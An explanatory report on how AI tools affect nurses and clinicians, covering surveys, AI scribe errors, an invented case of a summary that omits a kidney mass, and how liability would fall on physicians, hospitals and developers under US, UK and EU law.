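Nurses often meet several AI tools in one shift, so they may see problems that the buyer of each tool does not. In November 2026, the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the AI industry, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report on nurses' experience with these tools. Wells and Park listed the tools that nurses described in focus groups, added others from industry and news sources, and refined the list with feedback from workshops. They then examined three products in depth: Timpani for staff scheduling, Oxevision for monitoring patients, and Epic's tools for charting.

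The report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose night shift combines the experiences of real nurses. She deals with at least eight kinds of AI and corrects AI-written summaries and orders. She also looks after an older man who throws a shoe at the screen of an "AI nurse" that is supposed to help with his discharge. The system can't process his accent, and he doesn't understand how to follow up with his specialists.

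Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. They also argue that technical benchmarks are too narrow a test, because AI changes what nurses do and who has power over them. The AI Now Institute is open about its standpoint in *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*, which describes "action-oriented" research into what AI means for patient safety, workers' dignity, public spending and democratic accountability.

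Focus groups are a good way to discover problems that other tests miss. For example, a hospital that tests its discharge tool only on whether the instructions are correct would miss the man who can't make himself understood. But focus groups can't show how common a problem is. Susan's shift is an illustration, so the shoe does not count as an incident.

The American Nurses Association (2026), a less critical body, supports the complaint about responsibility. In April it brought together nursing leaders from practice, research, regulation and industry, who also listed unclear accountability among the main risks, along with over-reliance on AI and the mental effort that badly introduced tools require. This too is expert opinion, not based on a count of events.

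TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports on an August 2026 survey of 202 nurses by Black Book Research, a market research firm. Of the nurses, 55% said they spent more time checking or correcting AI output, and only 38% felt safe overriding AI. A third had become less willing to report a near miss. The percentages are rough because the sample is small, but the reluctance to report matters for any hospital that relies on incident reports to find AI errors.

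The nurses' answers also give reason to doubt the data that hospitals collect automatically. About half said they used workarounds to reduce alerts, and 52% had changed the timing of their documentation or the order of their care to avoid negative flags. A dashboard might therefore show fewer alerts and better timing even if patients' care had not improved. Some nurses have good reason to want fewer alerts. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in Sacramento, said there were so many false alarms that it was hard to tell when an alert was accurate, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*.

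### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians mostly ask for evidence they can inspect. Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust, has used an AI tool to draft discharge summaries since August 2025, and the NHS plans to offer it nationally. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* reports that the British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs first want more evidence that the tool is safe and properly regulated. GPs have a particular interest because they receive the summaries and usually did not see the patient in hospital.

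In the US, the health department asked how it could speed up the use of AI in care and received more than 7,300 comments. One of the three main messages was a request for more benchmarks and evaluation measures, according to TechTarget's *Inside HHS's AI push*. TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest* describes an international Elsevier survey of 2,757 clinicians, including 692 nurses. Only 42% of the nurses considered AI tools trustworthy. The nurses wanted tools that were easy to use with clear outputs (65%), comprehensive (62%) and transparent (61%), but none of these qualities guarantees accuracy.

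### What patients notice and want to know

Patients have found errors in AI-written records that staff missed. Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, has collected examples, several of which appear in The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. One AI scribe dropped the word "null" from a patient's result of "null demyelination", which meant no sign of a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. Another replaced a drug with one that had a similar name, and a third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had not prescribed or discussed.

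These stories can't show whether scribes make records worse. One in four adults has spotted an error in their NHS record, according to Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*, but that survey covered records in general, not just those written with scribes. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians. In the GP survey by Blease and colleagues, 55% of scribe users rated the AI's output better than standard notes, despite the errors they reported.

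For Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), YouGov polled 4,039 adults in April. Most (81%) wanted staff to tell them about the AI scribe and ask for consent before using it, and another 11% wanted at least the option to refuse. An explanation of how the NHS uses their data would make 63% more comfortable, and a clear commitment from the professional to check what the scribe wrote would make 69% more comfortable. Reviewers miss many errors, so a doctor who makes that commitment should know how well her checks work.

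The poll also suggests that some patients may withhold information when a scribe is present. Only 28% of people would be comfortable with a scribe in the room while they discussed their mental health, and 23% while they discussed domestic abuse, compared with 48% for a routine check. One patient who learned about the scribe afterwards said they would not have told the GP some things if they had known. An audit of notes would not find such omissions, because a note can match the recording and still lack the most important fact. Healthwatch therefore recommends that staff switch the scribe off when a patient asks, but warns that some patients won't feel able to ask and will avoid the subject.

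## Who answers for an error

When an AI error harms a patient, the patient may claim compensation, a professional regulator may question the doctor, and the hospital may try to recover its costs from the supplier. Different rules govern each process, and most were written before the software existed.

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man has a CT scan for stomach pain. The radiologist's report confirms gallstones, but its last paragraph describes a 3 cm solid mass in the left kidney and recommends an urgent urology appointment. The man's physician uses an AI tool to summarise his record for a gallbladder surgeon. The summary mentions the gallstones but leaves out the mass. The physician signs it, and the surgeon removes the gallbladder. Eleven months later the man notices blood in his urine, and by then the cancer has spread.

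### The physician

To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that the physician owed him a duty of care, that her care fell below the required standard, and that this caused him harm. She clearly owed him a duty, so the dispute would be about the other two points.

American courts generally ask what a reasonably competent physician would have done in the same circumstances. English courts generally accept what a responsible body of doctors would have done, unless that practice is illogical. By either standard, the physician would struggle to defend herself if she had ordered the scan, because a doctor who orders a test has to deal with the result, even if a later summary omits it. She would have a better defence if a colleague had ordered it and the report was one of 300 documents in the man's record.

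She could also point to the experiments in which most physicians missed planted errors. A court might accept that a competent doctor could have missed this error too, though it could still find her at fault for a common mistake. The same experiments would count against the hospital if her review was its only safeguard.

The patient must then show that the delay made a difference. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), an English doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless. The resulting delay in treatment cut the man's chance of surviving ten years without disease from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because, at 42%, he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. The man with the kidney mass would have a stronger claim if the delay had cut his chance of survival from 80% to 30%.

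Some American states compensate patients for the lost chance itself. In Massachusetts, for example, damages are the full value of the harm multiplied by the fall in the chance of survival. If the full value were $1 million, the figures from *Gregg v Scott* would give

$$\$1{,}000{,}000 \times (0.42 - 0.25) = \$170{,}000$$

The same omission can therefore cost a great deal in one place and nothing in another.

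### The hospital

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of a physician it employs. In the NHS, a state-backed scheme pays the compensation, so an employed doctor rarely pays anything herself, although she may still have to answer to the General Medical Council. Many American physicians are independent contractors, which makes it easier for a hospital to deny responsibility. Courts in many states still hold the hospital liable if the patient reasonably believed that the doctor was a hospital employee.

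A hospital can also be negligent in its own right, in how it chose, tested or set up the tool. In England, its hazard log, overseen by a Clinical Safety Officer, could be used as evidence. If the log lists omitted findings as a hazard and "the clinician will check" as the only control, it would show that the hospital knew about the risk and did little about it.

Small differences in the facts could shift the blame considerably:

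| What the investigation finds | Whose position it weakens most |
|---|---|
| The physician opened the scan report two days before she signed the summary | The physician |
| The surgeon also received the full scan report and did not read it | The surgeon |
| The hospital limited summaries to one page without testing the change | The hospital |
| The hospital gave physicians less than a minute to check each summary | The hospital |
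| The developer knew that its tool often dropped unexpected findings and told nobody | The developer |
| The developer changed the language model a week earlier without notice | The developer |

### The developer

The patient could also sue the developer for negligence, but a product liability claim may suit him better. He would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed him but, under strict liability, not that the developer was careless.

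American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product, particularly when customers use it online as a service. The developer may also argue that it only had to warn the physician, and that its instructions told her to check every summary. A patient who claims the design was defective often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. That may be fairly easy here, since ordinary software could copy every follow-up recommendation from a scan report into the summary word for word.

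The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Companies that build AI into medical devices or patient apps are liable as manufacturers, according to *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), an account of the rules by the consultancy Cognizant. A hospital that develops a tool for its own use can also count as a manufacturer.

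The directive also makes it easier for patients to prove their claims. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the developer refuses, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect seems likely, the court can presume that the product was defective. Claims that the physician or hospital was negligent still depend on each country's law, because the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

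In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity. It is unclear whether this includes software that a hospital downloads or uses online, so a patient harmed by it might have to prove negligence.

A tool that works well on average can be dangerous for particular patients. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation on an insurance provider's website, describes a fictional sepsis tool called VitalSign. A patient has unusual vital signs from earlier illness and recent surgery. His nurse notices too late that he has sepsis, and he dies. NSO asks whether the developer is liable if VitalSign outperforms ordinary care for most patients but fails people like him. Good average results would help the developer defend its design, but they would help little if the developer knew about the weakness and did not warn the hospital.

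### What the contract changes

Suppose a jury values the harm in the kidney case at $2 million and divides the responsibility like this:

| Party | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Physician, employed by the hospital | 30% | $600,000 |
| Hospital | 45% | $900,000 |
| Developer | 25% | $500,000 |

The hospital pays its own share and its employee's, which comes to $1.5 million. In some states the patient can also collect the developer's $500,000 from the hospital, which must then recover it from the developer. If the hospital's contract with the developer caps such claims at one year's fees, $150,000, the hospital loses the other $350,000 and pays $1.85 million in total. It could pay the full $2 million if it had also agreed to cover the developer's losses from drafts that staff failed to check.

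The patient never signed this contract, so it does not limit what he can claim directly from the developer. The new EU directive says this expressly.

Hospitals can protect themselves by asking for a warranty in the contract, a promise about how the product will perform. For example, the developer could promise that its tool will omit a recommended follow-up from no more than one summary in 1,000, measured on the hospital's own records. If the tool did worse, the hospital could claim for breach of contract without proving negligence. A promise of "high accuracy" would be almost useless because nobody could say when the developer had broken it.

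### Responsibility for errors that nobody could see

NHS England makes the person who uses the tool responsible for checking its output. In *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, it tells staff that they are "professionally responsible for any health and care information collected by ambient scribes" on their behalf. They are also accountable for the accuracy of whatever enters the record, and must check the notes soon enough for the review to be meaningful. The law firm Mills & Reeve reads the guidance the same way in *NHS England sets out the rules for safe use* (2026), which also describes a rollout of scribes in South West London to 10,000 clinicians in its first year.

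This position is sensible because people will probably check less carefully if nobody is responsible for the contents. But the guidance concerns professional duties, so it does not settle how a court would divide compensation between a doctor, a trust and a supplier.

Critics object that the clinician gets the blame for errors she had no realistic chance of catching. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association told TechNation that putting all the liability for an algorithm's output on the end user "seems misguided". He argued that the developer, the company that installs the tool or the organisation that buys it is often better placed to take responsibility. Cognizant adds that it is difficult to hold clinicians accountable for defects deep inside a system unless they can see its confidence level.

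The objection is much stronger for some errors than for others. It is fair to ask a physician why she didn't read a scan report that was one click away, but a doctor who doesn't speak Tamil has no way to notice that her scribe has mistranslated a patient's Tamil. NHS England says that someone who understands the language may need to check the translation. It also asks organisations to monitor the tool and train staff, so even in its view the clinician is not the only one with duties.

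*AI liability*, an opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review, proposes dividing liability according to what each party controls. Developers would answer for design, performance claims, known limits and telling customers about updates. Health systems would answer for local validation, training and how the tool fits into the work. Clinicians would answer for using the tool appropriately and checking it in proportion to the risk. This seems fairer than holding the person who signs liable for everything, but it could leave the patient suing three parties who blame each other. Letting the patient recover full damages from one of them, usually the hospital, would avoid that.

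Few countries have written such rules. The same article cites a survey, published by the World Health Organization's European office in November 2025, in which only four countries reported liability standards for errors by AI systems.

### The AMA's framework

On 13 October 2026 the AMA released a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance", as quoted by Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. The framework poses four questions, which would apply to the kidney case as follows:

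1. **What does the AI do?** It summarises the records of adult outpatients for referrals.
2. **What evidence shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails?** The hospital would need to know how often the tool omits findings that require action. A missed cancer is serious enough to justify a demanding test.
3. **What may it do, and under what conditions?** It may draft a summary, but a physician must approve it. The hospital could also require her to see every unresolved scan recommendation before she signs.
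4. **Who is accountable?** The answer depends on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

The second and third answers need regular review, and a tool could gain authority after good results or lose it after a bad update. The fourth question is the most useful for deciding who is to blame, because it leads investigators to ask who controlled the page limit and who knew about the omissions.

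The framework is not binding and sets no requirements for physicians or developers, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*. Each hospital still has to decide how many omissions are acceptable. The AMA plans to use the four questions in its work on liability, licensing and regulation.

*Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the AMA followed up on 29 October with a more detailed account of how different parties should share responsibility. On 9 November its House of Delegates adopted a policy that goes further. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA will campaign for laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its advice. The AMA also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, rather than the physician, to be liable when a defective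 clinical product harms a patient.

The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in moving liability to vendors. Its case is still strong where the doctor could not have seen the defect. It is weaker where the doctor signed without reading, which is the doctor's own failing even if the draft was defective. Protection for declining AI advice also needs limits. A doctor who has a clinical reason to reject a sepsis alert deserves protection, but one who ignores a correct alert without looking at the patient probably does not. The AMA itself says in its framework on the physician's role that patients will keep relying on physicians for judgement and accountability that technology alone cannot provide.

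The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license physicians, convened a group in October to draft recommendations on clinical AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision, KFF reports. The federation's leaders have previously argued that physicians should remain accountable for their use of AI. The recommendations will not bind the boards.

### What courts and regulators have decided

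No published malpractice ruling in the United States or the United Kingdom seems to have depended on an AI scribe's note or an AI triage decision. This is weak evidence of safety, because malpractice cases take years, the parties often settle in private, and a patient may never learn that software wrote the sentence that misled their doctor.

The closest thing to an official decision on the accuracy of AI-written records is the Texas attorney general's settlement with Pieces Technologies over its advertising. The Dallas company sold a tool that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or under one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that these figures were probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals, in breach of the state's deceptive trade practices law. At least four large Texas hospitals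 had used the company's products.

Pieces settled in September 2024. It denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, and no court decided whether the figures were true. It agreed to explain what its accuracy measures mean and how it calculates them, or to have an independent auditor check its claims. It also agreed to tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses of its products.

By the rule used for the penicillin recordings, a company would need about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors to support a rate of one in 100,000. A hospital that sees such a claim should first ask how many summaries it is based on. The case also shows that a regulator can act on an accuracy claim even if no patient has been hurt.

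In a proposed class action filed in November 2025, a patient alleges that Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, used Abridge's scribe to record his appointment in July without his knowledge. He says he found out from his notes, which stated that he had been told about the recording and had agreed to it. According to the complaint, neither was true, and more than 100,000 other patients may have been recorded.

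These are allegations, and no court seems to have published a ruling on whether they are true. California law generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording, and it allows damages of $5,000 per violation. For 100,000 patients that would be $500 million, though the patient who sued would have to win and persuade the court to treat all of them as a class.

NHS England, by contrast, does not require explicit consent for a scribe in direct care, but staff must tell patients at the start of the session and respect a refusal. In either country, a scribe should never write a consent statement by default. The note should include one only after the clinician has asked the patient and recorded the answer.

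### Laws on who decides and what patients must know

American states have acted faster on insurance denials than on medical records. Legislatures in 30 states passed 115 AI-related measures in 2026, according to a count cited by KFF. Eight states enacted laws that limit insurers' ability to rely solely on AI to deny or reduce coverage.

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each claim or request for prior approval individually before a health plan denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on another source's recommendation, as Knight describes in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by the software company CureIS. A 2025 Texas law is stricter about the software. It bars insurers from using AI to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination"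 and lets the state audit how they use it, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

A rule that a person must make the decision works only if she has enough time to review the case. If one medical director reviews 1,000 denials in an eight-hour day, she has about 29 seconds for each. Knight compares signatures made this quickly to those of an autopen, a machine that signs letters. CureIS has a commercial interest in this point because it sells systems for managing such decisions, but the arithmetic supports it. A regulator could check compliance by comparing review times with the length of the files, and by counting how often each director disagrees with the software.

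California has had a similar rule since January 2025, under which a licensed physician or other qualified professional must make denials based on medical necessity. Under another law from the same date, if a clinic uses generative AI to write a message to a patient about their clinical information, the message must say so and explain how to reach a person. The clinic can omit this notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Physicians missed many faulty drafts in experiments, so some faulty messages may reach patients without the notice. A California law enacted in 2026 requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI.

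None of these laws would clearly have helped the man with the kidney mass. Nobody denied him coverage, and the faulty summary went to a surgeon.

### What the audit trail must hold

Investigators can't divide responsibility in his case unless they can reconstruct what happened. Knight says most health plans can show that someone looked at a decision, but far fewer can show the exact data and rules behind it at the time. A hospital has the same problem if its record has changed since the physician signed.

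| What the hospital keeps | What it would establish in the kidney case |
|---|---|
| Input, exactly as the tool received it | Whether the tool had the last paragraph of the scan report |
| Model version, instructions and settings | Whether an update or the one-page limit preceded the omission |
| The unedited draft, with any warnings | Whether the tool left out the mass or a person deleted it |
| Every edit, with the name of the editor | Whether anyone added or removed a finding |
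| The approver, and the documents she opened | Who signed, and whether she had seen the scan report |
| The time of each step | How long she had the draft open, and whether the report had arrived by then |
| The final version and its recipient | What the surgeon actually received |

For a referral agent, the hospital also needs a record of each request the agent sent to other software and each reply, because a correct summary may never have left the hospital.

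The hospital has to keep all this long enough for a patient to discover the harm and sue. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for keeping logs, but the man learned of his cancer after eleven. In England, a patient generally has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the harm.

Consultation recordings are harder to justify keeping because they contain everything the patient said. NHS hospitals should normally delete them after sign-off, but if a patient asks for a copy before then, NHS England tells the organisation to pause the deletion. A reasonable compromise would be to keep every draft, edit and log for as long as a claim is possible, and to keep recordings for a shorter period that patients know about in advance.
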